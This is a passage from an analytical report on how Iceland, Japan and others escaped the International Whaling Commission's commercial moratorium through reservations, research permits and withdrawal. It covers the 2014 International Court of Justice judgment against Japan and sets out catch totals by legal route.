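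Only Sweden claimed that Iceland had to obey the ban. Sweden wrote in its note that the convention "enters into force in its entirety without Iceland benefiting from its reservation". Iceland replied on 4 June 2003 that this claim had no basis in international law. Under Article 21(3), paragraph 10(e) did not apply between the two countries, because Sweden had not opposed the convention's entry into force between them.

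If the reservation is permissible, Iceland's answer is correct. If it isn't, Article 21(3) does not help Iceland, and Sweden can argue that the invalid reservation drops out and Iceland remains bound by the rest of the treaty. But Iceland never consented to join without the reservation. Its instrument called the reservation an integral part of the document, and Iceland had spent sixteen months refusing to join on any other terms. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand drew a conclusion that follows more naturally from an invalid reservation but does not help protect whales, which is that the convention was not in force between them and Iceland.

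### Norway's claim that the vote settled the matter

Norway filed its own statement on 26 March 2003. It argued that the Commission had accepted Iceland's adherence on 14 October 2002, that this acceptance bound every member under the principle of Article 20(3), and that individual objections were therefore "without legal consequence".

There are two good reasons to support the argument. The whaling convention set up an organisation, the Commission, and it is awkward for an organisation to have a member that only some of the others recognise. Article 20(3) avoids this by requiring a single decision that applies to every member. The reservation was also an integral part of Iceland's instrument, so a vote to admit Iceland on that instrument is hard to separate from a vote to accept the reservation.

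But if the Commission had the power to accept the reservation in October 2002, it also had the power to refuse it in July 2001, when sixteen governments called such a vote illegal. According to the Government of Iceland, Norway itself had questioned the Commission's competence at Shimonoseki. By 2003 each side was using the other's argument, with the whaling states relying on a Commission decision and governments that had insisted on the Commission's authority filing separate objections.

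Norway's argument depends on the Cambridge vote, and Iceland's participation in that vote creates a worse problem. If a reserving state becomes a member only when the Commission accepts it, Iceland was not yet a member when it voted, and the motion would have failed without its vote. If Iceland was a member from the day it deposited its instrument, as it had argued in May, it was entitled to vote, but its membership did not need the Commission's acceptance.

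Finland voted for Iceland in Cambridge, according to Down To Earth, but objected to the reservation seven months later. Australia's objection left room for the Commission to decide again on Iceland's status, but the vote has stood and Iceland has remained a member.

### Whether a state may rejoin to gain a late exemption

Portugal made the simplest argument against Iceland's reservation, which is that Iceland was a party when the Commission adopted paragraph 10(e) and could have objected within the time Article V(3) allows, but did not. Chile made the same complaint and called the reservation "untimely" and inadmissible. An exemption claimed twenty years later defeats the purpose of the deadline, because other members can no longer respond with objections of their own.

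Leaving and rejoining would also be quick. A government that had missed the deadline for objecting could give notice on 1 January, leave on 30 June and rejoin on 1 July with a reservation to the rule it disliked. If that is lawful, a government can still opt out after the deadline by giving six months' notice and spending about a day outside the convention. After the Cambridge vote, Greenpeace asked what would stop other countries from leaving and rejoining on their own terms.

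New Zealand objected that the convention does not permit Iceland's reservation, which puts this complaint in legal terms. The reasoning would be that the drafters provided one way to refuse a Schedule rule, with a time limit, and so excluded any other. Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that would amount to an implicit prohibition of such reservations.

However, the text of the convention treats a returning state like any newcomer. Article XI lets a member leave without giving reasons, and Article X lets a government adhere by written notice, with no special terms for former members. A country joining for the first time in 2002 could not have objected in 1982, so it could have joined without accepting the moratorium only by making a reservation. Article V(3) regulates what members do after an amendment and does not mention conditions for joining. Chile found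 Iceland's reservation inadmissible, but it had attached its own reservation when it ratified in 1979, to protect its rights in a 200-mile maritime zone. It could therefore hardly argue that the convention forbids all reservations.

The argument that Iceland's reservation is incompatible with the convention's object and purpose is weaker than its popularity among the objectors suggests. Germany and the Netherlands called the moratorium "fundamental and longstanding", yet the convention allowed any member to refuse it in 1982, and Norway and Russia are still exempt as full members. The preamble gives the convention's aims as the conservation of whale stocks and the orderly development of the whaling industry. An exemption has the same effect on whales whether a state asks for it in time or late. Asking late may be unfair, but it is hard to see how it could make an exemption that the treaty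 offers to any member who asks in time incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

Iceland has the better case on the text of the convention. The lateness argument is a good reason to draft a treaty differently, but the drafters of this one did not include such a rule. A state that left for a single day to regain the chance to opt out could be accused of bad faith. That accusation is harder to sustain against Iceland, which stayed away and gave up its vote for ten years.

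The register lists reservations or declarations by seven parties, but only Iceland's exempts a government from a catch limit. Iceland's experience was unlikely to encourage others to try the same. The Commission turned it away twice, then admitted it in a vote that one supporter immediately regretted.

The votes did show an imbalance in the convention. The whaling states had no prospect of the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban. But the Commission decides other matters by simple majority, so they needed only one more vote than their opponents to exempt one country.

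### The hunt and the planned ban

Iceland waited until 2006, as it had promised. That year the Commission acknowledged that the talks on the management scheme had reached an impasse, and late in the year Iceland announced that it would resume commercial whaling. Iceland thus kept to the letter of its undertaking, because there was no longer any progress in the talks to wait for.

The exemption did not protect Iceland from outside pressure. American certifications brought no trade restrictions, but the European Union had more leverage. Davies notes that it bought 76 per cent of Iceland's exports in 2008. Iceland applied to join the EU in July 2009, and the European Commission replied in February 2010 that the country would need to do more to meet EU nature protection law, "in particular as regards the protection of whales". Davies thought that Iceland might lawfully continue whaling as an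 EU member under a derogation, a permitted exception to that law, but that this would be very difficult politically.

One company, Hvalur, still hunts whales. Gronholt-Pedersen (2026) reports in *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* that the company runs two catcher boats and employs about 150 people during the season. An interim government gave it a five-year licence in 2024. The quotas for 2026 were 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales, according to the Austrian animal protection group VGT (2026).

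Hvalur's boats resumed whaling in June 2026 after a two-year pause. They caught 93 fin whales in a 94-day season, about 25 days of which they spent in harbour because of bad weather, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026). *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026), from the regional news outlet Skessuhorn in western Iceland, reports that the company could use only 116 of its quota of 150 whales, because the licence required it to take the other 34 off the east coast, too far away to tow them to the whaling station in Hvalfjörður.

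Iceland's promise of a sound scientific basis is easier to defend for fin whales than their global status would suggest. Gronholt-Pedersen writes that the International Union for Conservation of Nature classes them as vulnerable worldwide but of "least concern" in the North Atlantic, where it considers the population healthy enough for managed hunting.

The government may end the hunt anyway. On 9 September 2026 it announced a whaling bill for February 2027. Early reports, such as Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026), treated a permanent ban as settled. A day later, AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reported more cautiously that the government was considering several ways to update the law, with particular attention to a permanent ban. The minister responsible, however, intends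 to propose a ban, citing animal welfare and the country's trade interests. According to Sæmundsdóttir (2026), in *Tollum hótað vegna hvalveiða sem verða bannaðar*, American officials have threatened tariffs on Icelandic goods over whaling, and EU states have made threats too. Sæmundsdóttir's newsroom learned of the tariff threat from its own sources.

The bill may not pass, although the government has a majority in parliament. Hvalur's chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, told Gronholt-Pedersen that earlier bills had all "ended in nothing", and one that went to consultation in October 2023 did come to nothing. In a poll from June 2026, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling, a third supported it and 26 per cent were neutral. *Enginn andvígur hvalveiðum* (Sæmundsdóttir, 2026) reports that when a panel of members of parliament had to take a position in early September, none declared themselves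 against whaling. On 29 September the council of Hvalfjarðarsveit, where the whaling station stands, unanimously passed a resolution defending the industry. Skessuhorn's *Sveitarstjórn mótmælir áformum um bann við hvalveiðum* (2026) describes the resolution as a protest against the planned ban. By early December 2026 there was no report that the government had dropped or postponed the bill.

A whaling ban would be an Icelandic statute and would leave the reservation in place, so a later parliament could repeal the statute and reopen the hunt without asking the Commission. If the government also withdrew the reservation, Iceland could regain the exemption only by getting the Schedule changed or by leaving the convention and rejoining again.

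## Research permits and withdrawal: Japan

After Japan gave up its objection to the moratorium, its whalers hunted for three decades under research permits from their own government. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for the main Antarctic programme were unlawful. Japan then started a smaller programme. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

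### Permits under Article VIII

Article VIII allows any member government to give its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions. Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the convention, so neither the moratorium nor the whale sanctuaries apply to it. A 1937 whaling agreement already provided for such permits, according to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's judgment against Japan.

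The article also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government directs what happens to the proceeds. Selling the meat is therefore lawful, and the proceeds can cover part of a research hunt's costs.

In return, the government must report each permit to the Commission at once and pass on its research results at least once a year. Since 1979, paragraph 30 of the Schedule has also required it to submit proposed permits to the Commission's Scientific Committee, most of whose members are scientists nominated by governments. The Committee can criticise a proposal but cannot block it. The Commission can pass a resolution against a permit, but its resolutions are only recommendations.

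This exemption is useful to a government that has missed the deadline for objecting, because the government can issue a permit at any time, for any species in any waters, without anyone's consent. The only real restriction is that the permit must be "for purposes of scientific research", and for 27 years no court ruled on whether Japan's permits met that requirement.

### How Japan moved from its objection to permits

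In 1987 Japan presented a plan to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a season in the Antarctic. The Commission recommended that Japan issue no permit until it had resolved the scientific uncertainties in the plan. Japan dropped the sperm whales, cut the number of minke whales to 300 and called the first season a feasibility study. The Scientific Committee held a special meeting on the revised plan in mid-December but could not agree, and the research vessel sailed six days later. Sumi recounts that in February 1988, with the hunt under way, the members voted by post to ask Japan to stop. The request passed by 19 votes to six, with two abstentions, but Japan did not have to comply with it.

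The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a non-profit body founded on 30 October 1987, four weeks before Japan's last whaling company dissolved. The International Whaling Commission publishes yearly figures for the hunts that followed, which include whales that crews killed but lost. They add up to 17,637 whales:

| Research programme | Seasons | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| JARPA (Antarctic) | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 6,816 |
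| JARPA II (Antarctic) | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 3,911 |
| NEWREP-A (Antarctic) | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 1,337 |
| JARPN, JARPN II and NEWREP-NP (North Pacific) | 1994 to 2019 | 5,573 |

Japan killed 1,941 minke whales in each of its last two Antarctic seasons under the objection. In its first season there under research permits it killed 273, a fall of 86 per cent. The catch then grew under the same exemption, to 440 in 1995/96 and 866 in 2005/06, although the ban had not changed.

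Australia later argued that the research was a cover for commercial whaling. It cited a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that supporters of the moratorium had justified it by the lack of good data on whale stocks, so it made sense to start collecting data as soon as possible. Both accounts can be true, because paragraph 10(e) ties any new catch limits to scientific advice, which gives a government that wants to resume whaling a genuine reason to do research. That reason does not explain why the research required killing so many whales, which became the main issue in court.

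### The test the Court applied

The whaling convention has no clause that sends disputes to a court. Australia could sue Japan only because both countries had separately accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, Japan as recently as 2007. Australia filed its case against JARPA II alone in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened.

Japan first argued that the decision to issue a permit was its own, and that the Court could check only whether it was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter standard, that the decision must be "objectively reasonable". The International Court of Justice agreed that a permit's purpose "cannot depend simply on that State's perception" and set a test with two steps:

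1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Is the killing "for purposes of" that research? To answer this, the Court examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

Australia wanted a definition of scientific research with four requirements: achievable objectives, lethal methods only where nothing else would work, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court declined to adopt it because the requirements described what one of Australia's experts considered good science and were not in the treaty. The Court also declined to judge whether Japan's objectives were worth pursuing. It held that officials could have motives besides research, and that selling meat did not by itself invalidate a permit. But a government could not fund its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

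Japan was therefore free to choose its research questions, use lethal methods and sell the meat, as long as it could show that the questions justified the number of whales it killed.

### Why the sample sizes decided the case

JARPA's target in its later years was 400 minke whales a season. JARPA II raised this to 850, plus or minus 10 per cent, and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan said the new programme was more ambitious because it would monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and model how whale species compete for food.

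The minke target came from a set of statistical calculations. Researchers need a larger sample to detect a slower change, or to detect the same change in less time. One of the things Japan wanted to track was the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If 90 per cent were pregnant at the outset, its researchers calculated that they would need these numbers of whales a season:

| Yearly fall to be detected | Over six years | Over twelve years |
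|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |

Australia accepted the formula but disputed Japan's choice of inputs. A researcher could choose inputs that required about 850 whales, or others that required only 50. Japan used six measures to set the overall target, and its research plan gave substantial reasons for its choices on only one, the age at which whales mature. Yet the choices consistently led to about 850. Australia claimed that Japan had picked the total first and worked backwards. The Court did not find this proven, but said the missing explanations supported the claim. Japan's own expert witness, Lars Walløe, conceded that the Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly.

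By Japan's own calculations, it needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a season to detect a chosen change in the age of maturity, but it planned to take only 50 of each. It also used a twelve-year period for these two species and a six-year period for minke whales, although it planned to review the whole programme every six years. Japan justified doubling the minke catch by the need to compare species, but the programme could not make that comparison. Walløe called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived", partly because the ships could haul in only the smaller fin whales.

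Japan reached its minke target only in the first season, when it caught 853 whales. Its catch averaged about 450 a season and was 103 in 2012/13. In seven seasons the fleet also killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan blamed the shortfall on a fire on its factory ship and sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The Court accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches but noted that they had fallen to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan cited. Japan also said that smaller samples would still give useful results if it ran the research longer or accepted less precision. This damaged its case because it implied that the programme had never needed 850 whales a season.

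Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Japan could not produce any study of whether non-lethal methods might replace some of the killing. The Antarctic programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales and did not address the programme's objectives. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

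### The ruling and the next programme

On 31 March 2014 the Court held by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits did not fall under Article VIII. It accepted that the programme broadly involved scientific research but found that the killing failed the second step of the test.

Without the exemption, Japan's hunt fell under the moratorium, which the Court held covers all whaling except genuine research whaling and aboriginal subsistence hunting. Australia therefore did not have to prove that the hunt was commercial. Japan had broken the moratorium in paragraph 10(e) every year since 2005 by issuing permits to kill whales. By taking fin whales, it had also broken the ban on hunting whales other than minkes from factory ships and the rules of the Southern Ocean sanctuary. Its minke catch did not break the sanctuary rules, because Japan's 1994 objection to their coverage of minkes still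 applied.

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permit that was not for scientific research. The Court thought this unnecessary because every member already had that duty. It said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning.

Japan said the same day that it was disappointed but would "abide by the Judgment" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014). It killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. The next season it began NEWREP-A. The quota was 333 minke whales a year (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Japan to exit whaling agreement*, 2018). The North Pacific hunt, which the case did not cover, continued throughout.

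Japan killed more Antarctic whales a year after the judgment than it had just before, although the new quota was 61 per cent below the old minke target. It killed an average of about 200 a season in the last four seasons of JARPA II, and about 334 in each of NEWREP-A's four. Because of the judgment, Japan lost one season and had to plan more carefully. A smaller target that the fleet can meet is easier to defend under the Court's test.

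No court reviewed NEWREP-A. In October 2015, before the program's first season, Japan changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about the living resources of the sea, which prevented another case like Australia's. The test for research permits in the Court's 2014 judgment is sensible and would suit other treaties with a research exemption, including any on AI. Its main weakness is that a government can avoid it unless the treaty makes a court's jurisdiction compulsory.

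### How Article XI works

A government that leaves on 30 June must give notice by 1 January, so the shortest possible notice is about six months. A government that gives notice a day late has to wait almost eighteen months to leave.

When one member withdraws, the others have an extra month, even after 1 January, to decide to leave on the same date. This serves the same purpose as the second period for objections. If one whaling state leaves and escapes the catch limits, its competitors do not have to observe them alone for another year. The extra month also makes a mass departure easier.

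Article XI sets no other conditions, so a departing government need not win a vote or settle its disputes first. It can also rejoin later. New Zealand, which later supported Australia in court, gave notice of withdrawal in 1968 and rejoined in 1976.

Japan announced its decision to withdraw on 26 December 2018, six days before the deadline. In its *Statement on Government of Japan withdrawal*, the International Whaling Commission confirmed that the United States had received the notice and sent it to all members. Norway and Iceland could have left with Japan but stayed. Each already had an exemption from the moratorium, so they had little to gain by leaving. Japan's membership ended on 30 June 2019, and the country allowed commercial whaling from the next day.

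### Why Japan left

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) gave two main reasons for withdrawing. It argued that many members now ignored one of the convention's aims, the orderly development of the whaling industry. It also complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, although paragraph 10(e) required it to do so by 1990.

The immediate cause was the Commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018. Japan proposed changes that would have allowed commercial catch limits for abundant stocks. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) describes the proposal as a substantial compromise to let members with different views coexist. The proposal failed by 41 votes to 27. Australia, the European Union and the United States led the opposition, according to Firstpost's *Japan withdraws from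 IWC to resume commercial whaling*, and Japan's vice-minister for fisheries, Masaaki Taniai, warned afterwards that the country might have to reassess its membership. The same meeting adopted the Florianópolis Declaration, which Defra, the British environment ministry, describes in *Japan's decision to leave the IWC* (2018) as setting out a future for the Commission "without the need for commercial or scientific whaling".

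Japan's complaint about the Commission is partly justified, since the members who oppose all commercial whaling would not have accepted a catch limit, however abundant the stock. But the convention only obliged them to consider one. Japan also had domestic reasons to change its policy. The Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a Japanese group that campaigns against whaling, argued that the government wanted to end research whaling because of problems it had created itself, including the cost of refurbishment.

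Japan could instead have tried to copy Iceland by leaving and rejoining with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). But Iceland got back in by 19 votes to 18, and Japan's side had just lost the vote in Florianópolis by fourteen. If the Commission had again insisted on voting on the reservation, Japan would probably have been left outside anyway, which suggests why this option was unattractive.

### What a former member still owes

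Japan's withdrawal ended only its future duties under the convention. Under the general rule, restated in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal does not cancel obligations or legal situations that arose while the state was a party, so Japan's breaches between 2005 and 2014 remain breaches.

The most important continuing duty comes from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which Japan is a party. Article 65 requires states to cooperate to conserve marine mammals and, for whales and dolphins in particular, to "work through the appropriate international organizations for their conservation, management and study". The article applies in the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast, and Article 120 extends it to the high seas.

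Lawyers can read "work through" in two ways. On a strict reading, a whaling state has to belong to the International Whaling Commission and follow its rules. On a looser one, it can cooperate from outside, and the plural "organizations" allows it to use other bodies as well. The looser reading fits the text better, because the drafters could have written "join" and did not. But the duty covers management as well as study. Japan shares a great deal of research with the Commission, yet it is hard to describe Japan as managing whales through the Commission when it sets catch limits for stocks on which the Commission's own commercial limit is zero.

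The moratorium binds only members of the whaling convention, but the law of the sea still applies to Japan, so Humane Society International was wrong to claim that Japan would now be whaling "completely outside the bounds of international law". Japan often answers its critics by pointing out that it hunts only in its own zone, as *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (2026), a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, acknowledges. That is a good answer to a charge of plundering the high seas, but the duty in Article 65 also applies in a country's own zone.

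Enforcing that duty would be difficult. The law of the sea convention has compulsory procedures for settling disputes, but Article 297 lets a coastal state refuse them in disputes over its rights to the living resources of its zone. Article 65 also contains no catch limit, reporting form or deadline for a tribunal to apply.

Japan made several further promises voluntarily. The Government of Japan told the Scientific Committee in 2019 that it would:

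- attend as an observer, which means without a vote;
- supply its commercial catch statistics and keep its research data open to other scientists;
- provide a ship and crew for the Commission's whale surveys in the North Pacific;
- hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, whose populations the Committee had assessed as abundant;
- calculate its catch limits by the Revised Management Procedure, a cautious method that the Commission developed but has never put into use for commercial whaling.

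These promises cover much of what a member has to do, and in places they go further, but Japan can change them without breaking the whaling convention.

### Whaling since the exit

Japan's withdrawal ended its Antarctic whaling. Australia had gone to court to stop the hunt and won, but Japan later resumed it. The Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) still called the withdrawal extremely disappointing.

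Leaving also removed the legal basis for that hunt, because only a member can use Article VIII to present a hunt as research under the convention. To keep hunting in the Antarctic, Japan would have had to defend commercial whaling on the high seas, thousands of miles from its coast, against states that read Article 120 strictly. This may be one reason it limited its whaling to its own waters, though it did not say so in its 2018 announcement.

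Japan's total catch fell by about half when it moved from research permits to commercial whaling. Under its last permits, it killed 306 whales in the North Pacific in 2018 and 334 in the Antarctic in 2018/19. It killed 307 in 2020, its first full year of commercial whaling, and 270 in 2022, according to the International Whaling Commission. The mix of species also changed. The North Pacific research catch in 2018 consisted of 171 minke whales and 135 sei whales. From 2020 to 2022, whalers took 187 Bryde's whales, 25 sei whales and between 58 and 95 minke whales each year.

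In 2024 Japan added fin whales to the list of species it had described to the Scientific Committee, with a limit of 59 for that year. The industry also has a new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, which is 113 metres long and can store 450 tons of meat. Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026) reports that the ship called at Hakata in August 2026 to encourage local people to eat more whale. Since the industry has to promote whale meat in this way, demand may limit its catch more than quotas do, much as Norway's hunt is limited by its fleet.

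Canada had already left the convention on 30 June 1982, about three weeks before the vote on the moratorium. It had closed its commercial whaling industry ten years earlier and has not reopened it. The International Whaling Commission lists 49 bowhead whales killed by indigenous communities in Canada between 1991 and 2022. Had Canada stayed a member, it would have needed the Commission to set a subsistence limit for these whales, but now its government decides alone. So few whales were involved that Canada's exit hardly affected the ban. Japan, by contrast, had been one of the Commission's leading members and left to hunt commercially.

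### Whether Japan is less bound than Norway

No international rule limits how many whales either country can catch commercially, and each sets its own limit.

Japan has fewer obligations than Norway on almost everything else. Norway is still bound by the rules on reporting, hunting methods and the protection of calves, and by the Southern Ocean sanctuary. Japan has none of these duties under the convention, although its own laws may impose similar ones. The gap will widen over time, because each new rule binds Norway unless it objects within ninety days, and new rules don't bind Japan.

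The difference has been smaller in practice. Japan kept supplying catch figures after it withdrew, and they appear in the Commission's records beside Norway's. Norway killed 581 whales in 2022, more than twice as many as Japan. Japanese whalers have also left the Antarctic, where they hunted in all but one season between 1987 and 2019, while Japan was a member.

But this restraint depends on Japanese policy. If Japan stopped reporting its catches or sent its factory ship back to the Antarctic, other governments could no longer accuse it of breaking the whaling convention, though they could appeal to the general duty to cooperate under the law of the sea. Norway, which is still a member, would be in breach at once if it stopped reporting. By withdrawing, Japan also gave up its vote on the moratorium, which it had spent three decades trying to lift.

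## What the opt-outs did to the ban

Whalers have killed more than 50,000 whales under the opt-outs since the moratorium took effect. That is a large exception to a catch limit of zero, but a small hunt compared with the industry that the Commission voted to shut down. Only three countries still take part in the hunt.

### Whales killed by each route

The International Whaling Commission's table of reported catches runs from the 1985/86 Antarctic season to 2022 and gives the legal basis of each hunt. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by five campaign groups, gives the catches for 2023. Together they produce these totals:

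| Legal basis | Whales killed by each country | Total, 1985/86 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Norway 16,634; Soviet Union 6,056; Japan 5,519 | 28,209 |
| Research permit | Japan 17,637; Iceland 562; Norway 289; South Korea 69 | 18,557 |
| Reservation | Iceland 1,478 | 1,478 |
| Outside the convention | Japan 1,430 | 1,430 |
| All routes | | 49,674 |

The totals leave out aboriginal hunting, illegal catches and the few whales killed in Canada. The research figure includes the whales Japan killed under permits that the International Court of Justice later found unlawful.

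ORCA reports that Norway killed 415 whales in 2024 and 429 in 2025. Japan killed 293 in 2025, according to the species counts in ORCA's *Japan’s 2025 whaling season*, and Iceland's whalers took 93 fin whales in 2026. These four catches bring the total to about 50,900, not counting Japan's 2024 catch or the 2026 catches of Norway and Japan.

A quarter of the whales killed by these routes died in the first two years of the ban. By the end of 1987, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union had killed 12,327 under their objections. Nobody hunted under an objection for the next five years. In 1991 the only whales killed by any of these routes were 288 minke whales that Japan took for research in the Antarctic. The yearly catch then rose to 1,921 in 2005, as Norway resumed commercial whaling and Japan expanded its research programmes. By 2023 it had fallen to 825.

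### Whaling before and after the ban

Whalers killed more than 700,000 whales in the 1960s, or over 70,000 a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Most of the decline in catches since then came before the ban. The Commission had already protected the most depleted species, and in 1979 it banned whaling from factory ships for every species except minke whales.

A fair comparison therefore has to start from the last years before the ban. The Commission's 1982 limit for minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere was 7,072, and Norway had been killing about 2,000 a year in the North Atlantic. Together these come to roughly 9,000 whales a year, not counting Japan's coastal whaling or Iceland's fin whales. This total is only a rough benchmark because it adds a limit to an average catch. The 825 whales killed in 2023 were about 90 percent below it.

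Whaling under the opt-outs also largely spared the rarest species. The International Whaling Commission's *List of catches since the moratorium came into place* counts 56,809 whales killed up to 2018, including those taken by aboriginal hunters, and 45,842 of them were minke whales. The Commission has no record of anyone catching a blue whale since the ban began, although Icelandic crews have killed a few hybrids of fin and blue whales.

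Of the seven governments that voted against the ban in 1982, four no longer hunt commercially. The catch table has no entries for Brazil or Peru, and after 1987 the Soviet and then Russian entries are all aboriginal hunting. South Korea took 69 minke whales under a research permit in 1986. Its later entries are all illegal catches, totaling 171 whales between 2000 and 2022.

Those 171 whales are almost all of the illegal catch that the table attributes to members. That is far fewer than the 50,000 killed under opt-outs, perhaps partly because the governments with the strongest interest in whaling had no need to hide it. However, the Commission knows only what members report, and Soviet fleets concealed a great deal of illegal whaling in earlier decades. A short list of violations is therefore weak evidence that members obeyed the ban.

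### A larger and more divided Commission

The mass walkout that some governments feared in 1982 never happened. Of the seven countries that voted against the ban, only Iceland and Japan left, 27 years apart, and Iceland later rejoined. The Commission had about 20 members in the 1970s and 50 in 2002. All 89 current members sent delegates to the Hobart meeting in 2026, Alberts reports.

Much of this growth came from governments that joined to influence the votes on whaling. States with no whaling industry joined before 1982 and provided the votes that passed the ban. Later recruits, many of them small countries that receive fisheries aid from Japan, narrowed the gap between the two sides. *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*, by the anti-whaling group OceanCare, reports that the country's own commissioner put Japanese assistance at more than 200 million dollars over two decades.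 Aid on that scale gives a government a reason to care about the votes even if its country has no whalers.

In June 2006, pro-whaling governments won their only majority for ending the ban. Japan proposed the St. Kitts and Nevis Declaration, which passed by 33 votes to 32 with one abstention. It stated that the moratorium was no longer necessary and that the Commission had failed to meet its obligations under the convention. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so the declaration was only a recommendation, and several governments that had voted against it formally dissociated themselves from it. By the 2007 meeting, new members had shifted the majority back to the ban's supporters.

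Bowman (2008), in *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, found the accusation hard to match to the treaty. The convention gives the Commission only two direct duties, to organise itself (elect officers and adopt rules of procedure) and to publish reports, and it does both. The real complaint was that some members oppose all commercial whaling however many whales there are, which the declaration called contrary to the convention's object and purpose. Bowman thought that charge serious but difficult to prove. He also thought it hard to deny that the Commission was "dysfunctional", and described it as largely "a venue for the recurrent reiteration of entrenched positions".

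The best example is the Revised Management Scheme. The Commission already had the Revised Management Procedure for calculating catch limits, and in 1994 members began negotiating the rest of the scheme, which was to cover monitoring and enforcement. They gave up in 2006. Neither side had much incentive to finish. Norway was already whaling legally and would have had to accept outside supervision in return for a quota. Governments that opposed whaling knew that a finished scheme would remove one of their best arguments for keeping the ban.

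A broader bargain failed in 2010. The Commission's chairman proposed that for ten years Japan, Norway and Iceland would stop whaling under objections, reservations and research permits, and would instead hunt within limits set by the Commission, below their existing catches. The moratorium would stay in the Schedule. The members could not agree when they met in Agadir, Morocco, that June. Without a deal, the whaling states could continue whaling and their opponents could keep the zero limit.

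The pattern has continued at recent meetings. In 2024 the members passed a European Union resolution supporting the ban, with Iceland abstaining, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a rival proposal. In 2026 the country submitted a draft that, according to ORCA's *Whales at a Crossroads*, would create a task force to revisit how the Commission calculates commercial quotas. OceanCare counted this as the country's third such proposal in four years. Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the draft, withdrew it on the last day of the Hobart meeting.

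The three-quarters rule also obstructs members who want stronger protection for whales, so the moratorium is now about as hard to strengthen as to lift. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed in Hobart, as it had in 2024, although most members favour protecting whales.

### Whale management and trade outside the Commission

In 1992 Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO). It studies whales and seals and advises its members on hunting them. It accepts hunting in principle, so it can give the advice on catch limits that the whaling commission withholds.

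NAMMCO does some of the work that the whaling commission cannot agree to do, but it has not replaced the commission, since Norway stayed in throughout and Iceland rejoined. In *Whaling advice in 2026*, NAMMCO and Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute used the commission's own Revised Management Procedure to recommend the limits that became Iceland's commercial quotas for the year. The limits were 28 per cent below their previous advice for fin whales and 23 per cent below it for minke whales.

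Governments that use the procedure on their own can also relax it. Its most important setting, the tuning level, is roughly the share of a stock's original size that the procedure is designed to leave after a century of hunting. The whaling commission chose 0.72. Iceland used 0.60 until 2024, and its first fin whale quota at the stricter level was 128 whales, compared with an earlier recommendation of 209. The Environmental Investigation Agency says Norway also uses a less cautious level than the commission approved, despite being asked not to in resolutions in 1992 and 1993.

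Whalers also need to sell the meat, and a second treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), forbids commercial trade between countries in the species on its Appendix I. Between 1975 and 1986 its members added each of the great whales to that list as the whaling commission protected them. Japan, Norway and Iceland entered reservations to several of the listings, which let them trade in those species with one another and with places outside the treaty.

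Iceland's hunt depends on this second set of exemptions. According to its trade statistics, Iceland exported 14,338 tonnes of whale meat to Japan from 2002 to 2023, over 99 per cent of its whale meat exports. Norway sent Japan 2,051 tonnes in the same period. If Japan had accepted the CITES listing of fin whales, Iceland's reservation to the moratorium would have been worth much less, because its whaling company would have lost its main market. An exemption from a production limit is most valuable when the buying country has a matching exemption from the trade rules.

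CITES also asks governments with reservations to keep reporting their trade, but the reporting has been poor. For 2006 to 2022, Iceland reported exporting about 13,600 tonnes of fin whale meat to Japan. Japan reported importing about 3,000 tonnes, although its own customs figures show almost 11,000. The customs records suggest that most of the missing meat entered Japan through ordinary channels and that Japan did not report it to CITES.

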